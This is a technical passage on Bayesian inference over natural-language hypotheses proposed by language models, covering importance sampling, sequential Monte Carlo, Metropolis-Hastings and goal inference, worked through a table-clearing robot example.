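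The missing wordings don't always affect which option wins. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a test for multiple-choice questions. If the total probability of all strings that aren't among the options is smaller than the gap between the two leading options, competition between wordings can't have changed the winner. In the example above, the gap is 1.4 percentage points and the other wordings of A alone total 5.4, so the test doesn't rule out a changed winner.

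How a system should treat duplicates therefore depends on its prior. With a word-count prior, it should merge them, for the reason given earlier. If the prior comes from a language model's probabilities, it should add up the probabilities of the duplicates. But it can only include the wordings it has, so an idea that the proposer happened to write in five ways gets a larger share of its true total than an idea it wrote once. Asking the language model for the same number of rewordings of every candidate first could reduce this bias.

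Holtzman and colleagues proposed a different remedy, dividing each answer's probability by its probability in a generic context for the same kind of task. This removes the advantage of common wordings, and it consistently improved the scores of GPT-2 and GPT-3 models on multiple-choice tests. But it wouldn't help with a prior, because a prior has to measure how probable an idea is before the evidence, and the division would remove that along with the effect of the wording.

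Duplicates are easier to find among programs. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, Chan and Cotterell (2026) built a system that recovers a hidden Python function from examples of its inputs and outputs. The system treats programs as equivalent if they give the same output on every input in a random sample, and adds up their probabilities.

Two programs that agree on a sample may still differ elsewhere, but Chan and Cotterell give a limit on how much. If a program with prior p agrees with the hidden function on all N sampled inputs, then, with a chance of at most d that the statement fails, the share of all inputs on which the two differ is no more than

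(ln(1/p) + ln(1/d)) / N

For a program with a prior of one in a billion, 1,000 sampled inputs and d = 5%, the limit is about 2.4%. A program with a higher prior gets a tighter limit from the same sample.

On CodeARC, a set of test problems of this kind, the method beat an agent that relied on the language model alone for most of the models tested, by up to 22 percentage points. But Chan and Cotterell found that badly calibrated priors from the language model limited its accuracy. They also prove that, if the answers contain no errors, the method returns the wrong group of programs exactly when some group with a higher prior than the right one fits every answer so far. Adding up the probabilities of equivalent programs stops an idea from losing because its probability is split among them, but the total can still be wrong.

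### Rules with exceptions

In many tasks the learner gets yes-or-no answers instead of random members of a concept. Ellis's likelihood for rules about shapes treats a person's answer as following the rule with probability 1 − e and as a guess otherwise. It also gives older examples less weight, because people forget. A robot doesn't forget, so it would need another reason to discount older examples, such as that people sometimes change their minds.

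This kind of likelihood doesn't divide by the size of the concept, so a hypothesis that only restates the data is less of a problem. A list of the shapes that got a "yes" and the true rule both predict every past answer correctly, so they have equal likelihoods, and even a mild prior can break the tie.

The scorer in *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* can allow for rules that hold only most of the time, with a separate error rate for each kind of exception:

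- If a scene obeys rule h, the result is positive with probability δ.
- If a scene breaks rule h, the result is positive with probability 1 − ε.

Setting both δ and ε to 1 gives a hard rule, which a single contrary result eliminates. (In the number game, by contrast, e = 0 means no errors.) For fuzzy rules, the system averages over a range of values centred on about 0.7 for δ and 0.9 for ε. At those values, a negative result from a scene that obeys the rule has a likelihood of 0.3 instead of 0.7, which lowers the rule's likelihood by a factor of 2.3. A positive result from a scene that breaks the rule lowers it by a factor of 9. Wrongly predicting a positive result therefore counts much less against a rule than missing one.

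The researchers ran the same system with hard and with fuzzy rules on Zendo games that people had also played:

| | Average score out of 8 | Share of variation in human accuracy explained |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rules | 6.55 | 10% |
| Fuzzy rules | 5.35 | 57% |
| People | 5.26 | |

The second column of figures measures how well the system predicted which rules and which kinds of test scene people would find difficult. Zendo's rules have no exceptions, so a scorer that assumes hard rules is correct and gets better scores. People seem to allow for exceptions anyway, which the researchers say may be sensible because few regularities outside games are exact.

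A scorer for intents needs the same tolerance, since people misspeak, make mistakes and leave things unfinished. As before, this tolerance makes it harder to notice when the true intent is missing from the candidates.

### Connecting a sentence to the evidence

All of these formulas require a way to check whether a number, a scene or an action fits the hypothesis. For number rules, Ellis had Codex, a language model for writing code, translate each sentence into a short Python program and ran it on every number from 1 to 100. This gives the members of the concept and their count, which is enough to compute the likelihood. A weaker model can also do the translation. Llama 2 fully replaced Codex in this role, although it was worse at proposing hypotheses.

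When a sentence is translated into code, the likelihood is computed from the program, which may differ from the sentence. As noted earlier, GPT-4 often failed to write a working program for a correct ARC hypothesis. A program also has to be exact where the sentence is vague. "Numbers around 20" could become 15 to 25, which has 11 members, or 10 to 30, which has 21. After four examples between 15 and 25, the narrower range has a likelihood 13 times as high, though the sentence gives no reason to prefer either range.

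For many hypotheses about people, a program can't compute the likelihood. In a proof of concept with a fixed list of products, Piriyakulkij and colleagues tried their method on a shopping assistant that asks questions to find out which product a customer wants. Each hypothesis was a product, such as a brand of shampoo, and the evidence was the customer's answers. They concluded that Python can't generally express whether a product agrees with an answer, so they asked a language model for the likelihood.

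Zhang and colleagues use a language model in a more restricted way. The model applies each hypothesis to an example and predicts its label, and ordinary software compares the prediction with the true label. A correct prediction multiplies the likelihood by 0.95 and a wrong one by 0.05, so each error makes the likelihood 19 times smaller than a correct prediction would. The model's own mistakes also count against the hypothesis, so if it misapplies the right rule twice, that rule's likelihood is 361 times smaller than it should be. This is a particular problem for rules that involve arithmetic, which Zhang and colleagues list among the method's limitations.

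When a language model supplies the likelihood directly, the wording of the question matters. The model should be asked how probable it is that a person with a given intent would have said "Clear the table", out of everything they might have said. Somebody who wanted the puzzle left alone (C) would probably have mentioned it. Asking only whether the sentence fits each intent would give no reason to choose between the three, because it fits all of them.

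Suppose the language model estimates that people say only "Clear the table" 40% of the time when they want A, 50% when they want B and 10% when they want C. Suppose also that the person wanted A at 50 of 100 recorded dinners, B at 20 and C at 30, and that we use these shares as the prior. The table compares this prior with the simplest word-count prior from above.

| Intent | Likelihood | Prior from records | Product | Prior from word count | Product |
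|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: dishes only | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| B: everything | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| C: leave the puzzle | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

A is twice as probable as B with the prior from the records, but B is about three times as probable as A with the word-count prior. The instruction and the likelihoods are the same in both cases, but with the word-count prior the robot would break up the puzzle if it acted on its best guess.

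If the evidence consists of actions, inverse planning can supply the likelihood. A planning program computes how well each available action would serve a given goal, and the usual assumption is that people choose better actions more often. If the person reaches past the puzzle to pick up a glass, this is less probable under B than under A, because someone who wanted everything gone might just as well have started with the puzzle. The probabilities of all the available actions add up to one, so the likelihood of an action depends on what else the person could have done. A person or program must first translate the English sentence into a goal the planner can use, and the goal-inference systems described later do this in different ways.

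### How well the scores match human judgments

Ellis provides the most detailed test of these choices. For the number game, Ellis used an older study in which eight participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely various numbers were to belong to each concept. The system had to predict their average ratings. With 50 to 100 proposals, its predictions matched the ratings decently using the prior from CodeGen and very closely using the fitted prior.

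The fit was much worse when the proposer wrote its hypotheses in Python instead of English, even with a fitted prior. The English version also turned its sentences into Python to calculate the likelihood, so English presumably helps by affecting which hypotheses are easy to propose and which look simple. The fit was also poor when the proposer hadn't seen the numbers.

Older systems needed far more hypotheses. The original model of the number game used more than 5,000. DreamCoder, a program learner that Ellis ran for comparison, used about 10,000 and still matched people less well. The comparison wasn't quite even, because Ellis fitted the new system's prior directly to human ratings, while DreamCoder learned its prior from the number tasks. When asked directly whether a number belonged, GPT-4 gave answers very different from people's. Ellis notes that this doesn't make GPT-4 wrong, because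 there is no correct answer to whether 30 belongs to the same concept as 60.

The second experiment had correct answers and used existing data from 1,596 participants in the shape task described earlier, which had 112 concepts and about 20 people for each. In each round, a participant judged one to five shapes and then learned the right answers. Participants did 25 rounds, and Ellis modelled the first 15, when most of the learning happened. The system wrote 100 new proposals in each round and kept the old ones.

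It explained 81% of the variation in people's answers (R² = 0.81), and its accuracy was within 3% of theirs. GPT-4 on its own did worse on both measures. The rival program learner, with its billion search moves, did slightly worse, even though its pool of hypotheses included some that the search had found using data from later rounds, which a participant at that point hadn't yet seen. Ellis had also fitted the rival's prior to human data, so a fitted prior alone doesn't explain the difference.

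Because the hypotheses are sentences, they can also explain people's mistakes. One concept was "the largest shape, if it also happens to be blue". People seem to have learned "the largest blue shape" instead, and the system made the same mistake and wrote it out.

The fitted prior mattered more in the shape task, where Ellis calls it critical, than in the number game, where the system worked reasonably well without it. The prior from CodeGen depended heavily on how a rule was phrased, which was a bigger problem for shape rules because they are more complicated than number rules and can be phrased in more ways. The sentence embedding reduced this problem by giving similar priors to sentences with similar meanings.

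The figure of 0.81 comes from people whose answers Ellis hadn't used for fitting and who had seen different examples. But they were learning the same 112 concepts as the people whose answers Ellis did use. The result shows that the fitted prior carries over to new people, but it is weaker evidence that the prior carries over to new concepts. Ellis tested only two of those, majority colour and least common colour, and the system learned both. For household instructions, somebody would first have to collect a comparable set of human judgments, and a prior fitted to talk about dishes might not carry over to talk about medicines.

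All the language models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and CodeGen, with 350 million parameters, was small even then. A much larger model might depend less on phrasing and make fitting less important. But Chan and Cotterell still found badly calibrated priors in 2026, so scale may not have solved the problem.

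## From proposals to a posterior

Once every candidate hypothesis has a prior and a likelihood, Bayes' rule gives the posterior by simply multiplying the two for each candidate and normalizing the results. But because a language model chose the candidates, careless arithmetic at this stage lets the model's biases in proposing hypotheses affect the posterior.

In the table example, multiplying the prior from the recorded dinners by the likelihood of the instruction gave 0.20, 0.10 and 0.03. Dividing each product by their sum and rounding gives a posterior of 0.6 for A (take the used dishes away), 0.3 for B (remove everything) and 0.1 for C (clear the table, but leave the unfinished puzzle). The robot can then use this posterior as the prior for the next piece of evidence.

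Suppose the person then starts clearing the table herself. She carries a plate to the kitchen, comes back for a newspaper and wipes around the puzzle without moving it. The probability table shows how likely each action would be under each intent and how the posterior changes.

| | A: dishes only | B: everything | C: leave the puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Likelihood of removing a plate | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
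| Posterior after the plate | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Likelihood of removing a newspaper | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Posterior after the newspaper | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Likelihood of wiping round the puzzle | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Final posterior | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.60 |

Someone who only wants the dishes gone will probably pick up a plate but seldom a newspaper. Someone who wants everything gone would usually move the puzzle instead of wiping round it. Multiplying the prior by all three likelihoods gives 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0054 for A, 0.0012 for B and 0.0100 for C. These sum to 0.0166, so C's posterior probability is 0.0100 / 0.0166, or 60%.

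A is the most probable after the plate, B after the newspaper, and C at the end. The order of the actions does not affect the final posterior, because multiplication gives the same product in any order.

### When the proposer repeats itself

Now suppose a language model supplies the candidates. Given the instruction and a description of the three actions, it generates A 70 times, B 28 times and C twice in 100 samples. We ignore paraphrases by assuming that all copies of an intent have the same wording.

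One could give each of the 100 sentences a weight of prior times likelihood, add up the weights for each intent and divide by the total. The result is badly wrong:

| Intent | Copies | Prior × likelihood | Sum over copies | Share, counting every copy | Correct posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0.0054 | 0.378 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| B | 28 | 0.0012 | 0.034 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| C | 2 | 0.0100 | 0.020 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

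The priors and likelihoods are all correct, yet C has fallen from 60% to 5% because the proposer seldom writes it.

The correction follows from asking what weight each copy should have. In N samples, hypothesis h appears about N × q(h | D) times, where q is the proposal distribution. If each copy has weight w(h), the copies together weigh N × q(h | D) × w(h). We want this total to be proportional to p(h) × p(D | h), however often the proposer writes h, so the weight has to be

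w(h) = p(h) p(D | h) / q(h | D)

This is the *importance weight*, used in *importance sampling*. With q equal to 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02 for A, B and C, each copy of A has a weight of 0.0054 / 0.70, or about 0.008, and each copy of C has a weight of 0.0100 / 0.02, or 0.5. The total weights for A, B and C are 0.54, 0.12 and 1.00, and dividing each by their sum gives the correct posterior.

If a proposer ignores the evidence and samples from the prior, then q(h | D) = p(h) and the weight in the formula is just the likelihood. If it samples from the exact posterior, no weights are needed, and one can simply count its sentences. Even with this perfect proposer, weighting every copy by prior times likelihood would be wrong, because it would count both the prior and the likelihood twice and raise C from 60% to 77%.

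The errors in importance sampling shrink towards zero as the number of samples grows, provided q is above zero for every hypothesis that has any posterior probability. With only 100 samples, though, the estimates can vary widely. If the proposer writes C 2% of the time, 100 samples will contain exactly one copy of C in 27% of cases, and the weights then give C about 43%. With four copies, C gets about 76%. In 13% of cases there is no copy of C, so it gets zero probability however the other samples are weighted.

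### Importance sampling when q is hidden

Providers of closed models usually return text without the probability of the whole answer, so the user cannot calculate q. Ellis derives the same importance weight but could not use it with GPT-4 for this reason. With an open model, the user can get the probability of a particular sentence, but the relevant probability is that of proposing the idea in any wording. Asking for a list of ten rules makes the calculation harder still, because the probability that a rule appears then depends on the rules above it.

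Ellis instead merges the duplicates and weights each remaining hypothesis by its prior times its likelihood. In the table example, this gives the correct posterior. Merging has the same effect as dividing each hypothesis's number of copies by its observed share of the samples. For A, 70 copies divided by 0.70 is 100, and for C, 2 copies divided by 0.02 is also 100, so the number of copies doesn't affect the weight. This also removes some of the noise, since C gets the right weight whether it appears once or four times.

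Unlike importance weighting, merging makes no allowance for hypotheses that the proposer didn't write. The importance weight of a rarely proposed hypothesis is large partly because it represents other, equally rare hypotheses that weren't sampled. Merging gives each candidate only its own weight, so when many hypotheses that are each unlikely to be proposed together hold much of the posterior, a merged sample of a few dozen will understate their share.

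If the priors and likelihoods are correct, the ratio of any two listed candidates' posteriors is exactly right, even if the list is incomplete. Their absolute values are right only if the list is complete. If the missing hypotheses should have had a share m of the posterior, every listed candidate's probability is too high by a factor of 1 / (1 − m). Without C, m is 0.60, and A rises from 33% to 82%. Because m can't be calculated from the weights alone, nobody can tell from them whether Ellis's condition, that the proposals cover much of the posterior, holds in a given case.

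### Keeping a small set of hypotheses up to date

Importance sampling handles all the evidence in one go. A robot that watches someone clear a table gets its evidence one action at a time and would have to start again after each. *Sequential Monte Carlo* avoids this by keeping a set of hypotheses, called *particles*, each with a weight. When new evidence arrives, the algorithm

1. changes some of the particles, to explore alternatives;
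2. recalculates every weight with the new evidence included;
3. draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, which removes poor hypotheses and duplicates good ones.

*Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* gives the first of these steps to a language model and calls the result LLM-SMC-S. GPT-4 rewrites only the particles that fit worst. In the table example, suppose the robot's particles include A and B but not C. After the person has wiped round the puzzle, the likelihood of all three actions is 0.009 under A and 0.004 under B, so B would be revised. Given B ("remove everything") and the latest action, a language model could easily write C ("remove everything except the puzzle"), which the robot's first proposals had missed.

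The weights again require q, this time the probability that the revision step produces a given hypothesis, and GPT-4 does not provide it. The method in the paper's appendix avoids this problem by making the random choice outside the language model. The system queries GPT-4 at a temperature of zero, where a model always picks the most probable next word, so the same prompt should always give the same revisions. It pools the revisions with the existing particles and draws each new particle from the pool, giving every member an equal chance. q is then one divided by the size of the pool.

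The weight of a new particle h′ is

w(h′) = [1 / q(h′)] × (1/n) × Σ w(hᵢ) γ′(h′) r(hᵢ | h′) / γ(hᵢ)

The sum runs over the n old particles hᵢ. The function γ is the prior times the likelihood of the old evidence, and γ′ also includes the new evidence. The term r is a notional probability of going back from the new hypothesis to the old one, which the researchers set to the same value for every string up to a maximum length. Since q is also the same for every member of the pool, only γ′(h′) changes with h′, and normalising the weights cancels everything else. This leaves prior times likelihood, the same weight that Ellis gives to merged candidates. In this version, the sequential method affects only which hypotheses are in the pool.

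The paper also proves that if the old particles have proper weights, so do the new ones, which means that averages over many runs are correct up to a constant. The proof requires that q could produce every hypothesis with nonzero posterior probability, because it replaces an average over draws from q with a sum over all possible hypotheses. The researchers drew uniformly from a pool, which gives zero probability to every sentence outside it, so the proof does not cover the algorithm as they ran it. Adding a tiny chance of drawing any other string would satisfy this requirement, but almost none of those strings would be a sensible hypothesis. In practice, LLM-SMC-S has the same guarantee as merging, which is correct ratios within the pool.

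Drawing a new set of particles can also delete a hypothesis too early, and the hypothesis then returns only if the language model writes it again. After the plate, C has a posterior of 7%. If the robot then draws 20 particles independently, there is a 25% chance that none of them is C. With 70 particles, the chance is below 1%.

### What sequential updating achieved

The main test of LLM-SMC-S was Zendo. After seven experiments, the player judges eight test scenes. Half of these obey the hidden rule, so random guessing scores 4 on average.

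The researchers' second test, ActiveACRE, is based on a task from developmental psychology. Some of the eight objects in each task are "blickets", which make a machine produce a sound. The learner sees that the machine makes the sound with all eight objects on it, tries seven other combinations and then predicts the result for every possible combination. A task counts as solved only if all of these predictions are right.

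| Method | Zendo, score out of 8 | ActiveACRE, tasks solved out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model prompted directly | 4.60 | 0 |
| People | 5.26 | |
| Hypotheses from all the evidence at once | 6.01 | 2 |
| The same, with revision of the best hypothesis | 6.18 | 3 |
| LLM-SMC-S, updating after each experiment | 6.55 | 7 |

The methods in the last three rows all use hard rules, and all three beat direct prompting in Zendo by a large margin. The directly prompted model also chose its own experiments, so part of that margin comes from better experiments. The advantage of LLM-SMC-S over the other two is less certain. In Zendo, it beats the version with revision by 0.37 points. Their standard errors are 0.13 and 0.14, so that gap is about twice what chance alone would typically produce. Solving 7 of 20 tasks instead of 3 could well be luck.

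Since all three systems weight their candidates in the same way, the difference between them must come from which candidates they had and which experiments they chose based on those candidates. For example, in a case from the appendix, the system that revised its best hypothesis started with "Blue blocks must not touch green blocks" and changed it to a ban on blue blocks touching any colour but red. A later experiment contradicted the new rule, and the system could not then repair it, whereas LLM-SMC-S passes a contradicted rule back to the language model.

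Explicit scoring alone does not guarantee an improvement. When the researchers used fuzzy rules, which allow exceptions, and processed all the evidence at once, the system scored 4.57 in Zendo, no better than direct prompting. It considered at most 30 different hypotheses, because fuzzy rules never completely rule out a hypothesis and the calculation became computationally demanding. Updating after each experiment raised the fuzzy version's score to 5.35.

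Sequential updating also helps predict how people learn. Piriyakulkij and colleagues applied LLM-SMC-S to all 250 of the list algorithms mentioned earlier, while the previous study with the same human data had modelled only the 100 easier ones. When they replaced sequential Monte Carlo with importance sampling on all the examples at once, the system became worse at predicting which algorithms people find hard.

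LLM-SMC-S best matched the human learning curve, meaning how accuracy rose from one example to the next, for 70 of the 100 algorithms compared. The older program search and importance sampling were each best for about half of the rest. In the Zendo study, when the rules were fuzzy, the sequential system explained 57% of the variation in human accuracy, and the version that took in all the evidence at once explained 5%.

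These figures measure how closely a system resembles people, and it can resemble them by making the same mistakes. In the order effects described earlier, for example, people and the system both settle on a different number concept if 31 comes early than if it comes late. An exact Bayesian calculation with independent examples can't produce this effect, because multiplying the likelihoods in a different order gives the same result. The effect therefore has to come from which hypotheses a learner is still considering when the later numbers arrive.

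The effect of changing the number of particles supports this explanation. In the human experiment, some participants had to remember three unrelated numbers while they learned the concept, and this made them stick more firmly to their first idea. Piriyakulkij and colleagues reproduced the difference by cutting their system from 70 particles to 20. With fewer particles, a low-probability hypothesis is more likely to disappear before the evidence starts to favour it, as C did in the calculation above. Using fewer particles is a sensible way to model distraction, but it would be a poor choice for a robot whenever extra particles require little computation.

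### Accepting or rejecting one change at a time

*Metropolis-Hastings* is an older method that needs only one current hypothesis h. At each step, a proposer suggests a replacement h′, and the algorithm accepts it with probability

α = min(1, [p(h′) p(D | h′)] / [p(h) p(D | h)] × [q(h | h′) / q(h′ | h)])

If the sampler rejects the replacement, it keeps h. Over a long run, the share of steps spent on a hypothesis approaches its posterior probability. The first fraction makes the sampler more likely to accept hypotheses with a higher posterior. The second corrects for the proposer proposing some hypotheses more often than others, as division by q does in importance sampling.

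Suppose the proposer writes A 70% of the time, B 28% and C 2%, whatever the current hypothesis is. If the current hypothesis is A and the proposer writes C, the first fraction is 0.0100 / 0.0054 = 1.85 and the second is 0.70 / 0.02 = 35, so the algorithm always accepts. In the other direction, the fractions are 0.54 and 0.029, so it accepts a change from C to A 1.5% of the time. The algorithm takes 50 steps on average to get from A or B to C but then stays there for about 76, so C accounts for 60% of all steps in the long run.

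*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), which uses Metropolis-Hastings to draw better answers from a language model, sets out two mild conditions for this to work. The proposer must be able to eventually reach every region with nonzero probability, and the algorithm must not get trapped in a regular cycle. The model's probabilities are also visible in that setting, so the correct value of α can be computed.

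The conditions do not limit how long convergence takes. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) warns that convergence can take exponentially many steps when there are very many possible texts or the proposals are poor. Even with three hypotheses, a run of 20 steps that starts at A has a 67% chance of never reaching C.

Twenty steps is what Zhang and colleagues used for one of the two versions of their system. It runs Metropolis-Hastings on ten hypotheses in parallel. At every step, Llama 3 reads a hypothesis together with its predictions for ten examples and the correct labels, and writes a revised version. The system accepts the revision with probability

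α = min(1, p(batch | h′) / p(batch | h))

where the batch is those ten examples. The prior and both q terms have gone, because Zhang and colleagues could not calculate them.

Leaving the prior and proposal probabilities out of the Metropolis–Hastings acceptance ratio is exact if p(h) q(h′ | h) = p(h′) q(h | h′) for every pair of hypotheses, because they then cancel. The likelihood must also cover all the evidence. The equality holds in the simplest case, where the proposer draws every suggestion from the prior without looking at the evidence or the current hypothesis. It also holds if the prior gives all hypotheses equal probability and the proposer is as likely to turn h into h′ as h′ into h. A language model that reads the current hypothesis and its errors to write a better one fits neither case.

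Zhang and colleagues admit that their shortcut breaks the guarantee, and say that the algorithm targets a distribution close to the posterior. How close depends on the proposer. With the 70/28/2 proposer from the table example, the simplified rule treats q as the prior, so the robot would end up with 67% for A and 21% for C, even if it ran forever and used all the evidence at each step.

Each revision is also judged only on the batch that prompted it, so a sentence that merely restates those examples will do well. Since the rule accepts any revision that does at least as well on the current batch, one that happens to get these ten examples right can replace the correct hypothesis, even if it would have failed on the previous ten.

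### Ten hypotheses about a sum of digits

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the rejections matter by accepting every revision. On sum parity, the digit-sum task described earlier, accuracy fell from 97.2% to 75.0%. They conclude that the method works because of the accept-or-reject step.

The evidence for this on sum parity is weaker than it looks. Each figure is an average over three runs, and in the paper's two other reports of the full method with ten hypotheses on this task, it scored 90.6% in the main comparison and 75.6% in a test of different numbers of hypotheses. The 75.6% is practically the same as the score without rejection. A task in which the system had to find a linear formula gives better support, with an average squared error of 2.09 without rejection and between 0.66 and 1.00 in the three reports of the full method.

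The second version of the system, which uses sequential Monte Carlo, achieved the 100% on sum parity reported earlier, compared with 67.2% for an equal vote. It weights its ten hypotheses by how well they fit the last 40 examples, and flattens the weights early so that a hypothesis that fits by chance doesn't immediately get most of the weight. When the weights become too unequal, it replaces poor hypotheses with copies of good ones. Llama 3 then revises all ten, using a low temperature for the better half and a high temperature for the worse half to encourage larger changes there.

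To decide when the weights are too unequal, the system calculates the *effective sample size*, 1 / Σw². With ten hypotheses, it is 10 if all have the same weight and 1 if one has all the weight. In one run on sum parity, it dropped to 1.2 at the fourth measurement and rose to 8.5 at the fifth. Probably one hypothesis stated the correct rule and received nearly all the weight, and the system then filled the set with copies of it. At the end of such runs, all ten hypotheses stated the correct rule, in four to nine different wordings.

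In the example run for one numerical task, fitting a quadratic formula, the effective sample size was 1.00 at the last step. One formula had practically all the weight, so the system filled the set with copies of it. Llama 3 then revised each copy, and all ten results counted equally in the prediction. The differences between the final formulas therefore came from this last revision, and according to the published pseudocode, the system doesn't score the revised formulas before making its prediction. Skipping that scoring does no harm if the revision only rewords a good rule. Zhang and colleagues describe the weighting as pragmatic and not as a formal sequential Monte Carlo method.

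Both versions take about 15 times as long as a single run of the method they build on, and about three times as long as five runs. For a problem like sum parity, the faster option of weighting the rules from five separate runs by likelihood would almost certainly have been enough. The five runs included the correct rule each time, and a wrong rule that gets half of the 100 training examples right has a likelihood lower by a factor of 19^50. Running ten hypotheses side by side makes more sense when separate runs seldom find a good hypothesis and the system has to build one by successive revisions.

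### Showing the proposer only half the evidence

Another way to deal with a hidden q is to control what information the proposer receives. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* for predictions that a person can check, such as whether a patient will return to hospital. Their system, BC-LLM, chooses a few yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?", and combines the answers with a simple statistical formula. Each hypothesis is a whole set of questions. The system removes one question at a time, prompts a language model for replacements and uses a Metropolis-Hastings rule to decide whether to adopt one.

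Feng and colleagues start from the two idealised proposers described above. If the language model sees no data, one can treat its suggestions as draws from its prior, and comparing likelihoods is then the exact rule for accepting them. But most suggestions will be irrelevant, and time will be wasted rejecting them. If the model sees all the data, and one assumes that it samples from the posterior, the formula for α always gives 1, so the system would have to accept every suggestion, good or bad.

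BC-LLM takes a middle course. It shows the language model a random part of the data, for example half, and uses the rest to judge the suggestion. Call the two parts S and R. If the model responds to S like a perfect Bayesian, then q(h | S) is proportional to p(h) × p(S | h), and

p(h) p(S | h) p(R | S, h) / q(h | S) ∝ p(R | S, h)

The prior and q cancel, so neither needs to be known, and only the likelihood of the withheld data remains. This also avoids the weakness in Zhang and colleagues' rule, because a suggestion that only restates the examples in S gains nothing on R.

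Because language models are not perfect Bayesians, their suggestions may not correspond to any consistent prior. Feng and colleagues claim that the system finds the right questions even then. According to their theorem, the probability on the sets of questions that predict best approaches 1 as the amount of data grows without limit, provided certain regularity conditions hold.

The table example shows how much such a result depends on the proposer. Suppose the proposer sees the plate and the newspaper, and the robot withholds the wiping from it. A perfect Bayesian proposer would write A 25% of the time, B 56% and C 19%, and the rule would give the correct posterior of 60% for C. If the proposer instead sticks to 70%, 28% and 2%, the rule gives 90% for A and only 6% for C, which is nearly as bad as counting every copy.

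More evidence eventually corrects this. Each time the person wipes round the puzzle, the withheld likelihood favours C over A by a factor of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, while the proposer's preference for A stays at 35 to 1. After the fourth time, C, the right intent, has overtaken A, because 2.5^4 is 39, but its probability is only 53% when it should be 97%. So the theorem supports the claim that BC-LLM tolerates a poor proposer when data are plentiful, but it is little help to a robot that has to act on three observations.

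The theorem also describes the result of running the algorithm until it settles. Feng and colleagues made only five passes through the questions in their experiments, whereas standard Bayesian methods often draw thousands of samples. They found that five passes, helped by a good starting set, were enough for accurate predictions, and they recommend about ten for measuring uncertainty. In practice the system also evaluates several suggestions at once, and the rule for this requires values of q. BC-LLM gets them by prompting the language model to state a probability for each of its suggestions. Nothing ensures that a model that states 0.4 for a question would write that question 40% of the time.

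The experiments are still encouraging. In one, the researchers generated labels for real hospital notes from five known questions about alcohol, smoking, drugs, unemployment and retirement. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted the labels as well as a model that was given the true questions. Its posterior remained spread across several versions of the smoking question, which is reasonable because the data could hardly distinguish them.

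In another experiment, BC-LLM had to distinguish related bird species in photographs. The researchers deliberately made it harder to propose useful hypotheses by not telling the language model that the labels were species. BC-LLM reached an accuracy of 68.0%, compared with 64.0% for a single round of suggestions with no accepting or rejecting, but the margins of error overlap.

These tasks had dozens to hundreds of labelled examples, and the proposer had some chance of suggesting a useful question each time. Every accept-or-reject rule needs that chance. If the language model would never propose C, the posterior will still be divided between A and B even after the robot has watched the person wipe around the puzzle every evening for a year.

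## Inferring what a person wants

When the hypotheses are goals, the evidence is what someone says and does. Checking whether a number fits a rule gives a definite answer, but a person pursuing a goal can pick up the wrong plate, look for something where it no longer is, or change their mind halfway. The likelihood has to allow for these possibilities, so it always contains some model of how people behave, even if that model is never stated explicitly.

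### People make mistakes and change their minds

Inverse planning usually allows for mistakes with this formula:

p(a | g) = exp(β V(a, g)) / sum of exp(β V(a′, g)) over every available action a′

Here V(a, g) measures how well action a serves goal g, and β describes how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0, people act at random, so their actions carry no information about their goals. At a very high β, they always choose the best action, so a single mistake rules out the true goal.

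The choice of β can change the answer. Suppose someone who wants B (remove everything) can either move the puzzle (value 2) or wipe round it (value 0). With β = 2, the formula gives wiping round it a probability of 0.018, close to the 0.02 we used earlier. With β = 0.5, it gives 0.27. If we use 0.27 and leave the other numbers alone, B's probability rises from 7% to 51% and C's falls from 60% to 32%. A robot using the lower β, which assumes people choose more carelessly, would then break up the puzzle.

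Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, call this model of behaviour an oversimplification, because people can be biased or short-sighted and may not know what they want. The formula also takes a lot of computation. It needs V for every goal, and finding V can mean solving a separate planning problem for each one, as Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues point out in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026). Several systems therefore ask a language model what a person with a given goal would do.

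People also act on what they know, and they may not know everything the observer does. In the restaurant test by Gelpí and colleagues, a person who at first can see only an open Chinese restaurant walks on until the Japanese restaurant comes into view, then turns back and eats at the Chinese one. If the Japanese restaurant was closed, the walk suggests that the person wanted Japanese food most. If it was open, the same walk doesn't suggest any clear preference. The hybrid gave "Japanese first, then Chinese, then Mexican" a probability of 48.4% in the first case, the figure reported earlier, and only 0.3% in the second. GPT-4o, asked directly, gave this hypothesis less than 2% in both cases, so its answer hardly depended on whether the restaurant was open.

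Finally, people's goals change, but ordinary Bayesian updating assumes that one hypothesis is true throughout, so old evidence counts as much as new. Suppose a robot has become 99.8% sure of C (leave the puzzle), with 0.1% each for A and B, when the person decides to clear everything after all and starts putting the puzzle in its box. If this action has a likelihood of 0.4 under B and 0.01 under A and C, the probability of B rises to only 4%, and to 62% after a second such action.

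The remedy is to allow for a change before each update. If there is a chance s that the person has picked a new goal since the last action, the prior for the next update is

(1 − s) × (current posterior) + s × (original prior)

With s = 5% and the original prior of 60%, 30% and 10%, B reaches 39% after the first action and 96% after the second. The drawback is that the robot can never start an update more than 95.5% sure of C, however often it has seen the person protect the puzzle.

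### Predicting what each goal would lead someone to do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, whose Block Words test was described earlier, still use a planner. Their system proposes goals from statistics about subgoals, such as a partly finished stack of letters. A stack that already reads "ower" would suggest "power", "tower" and "lower". Inverse planning then weighs each proposed word against the person's moves. If a T lay within easy reach and the person dug out a P instead, "tower" would lose most of its probability. The system updates a limited set of words by sequential Monte Carlo, so it doesn't have to plan for every word in the dictionary.

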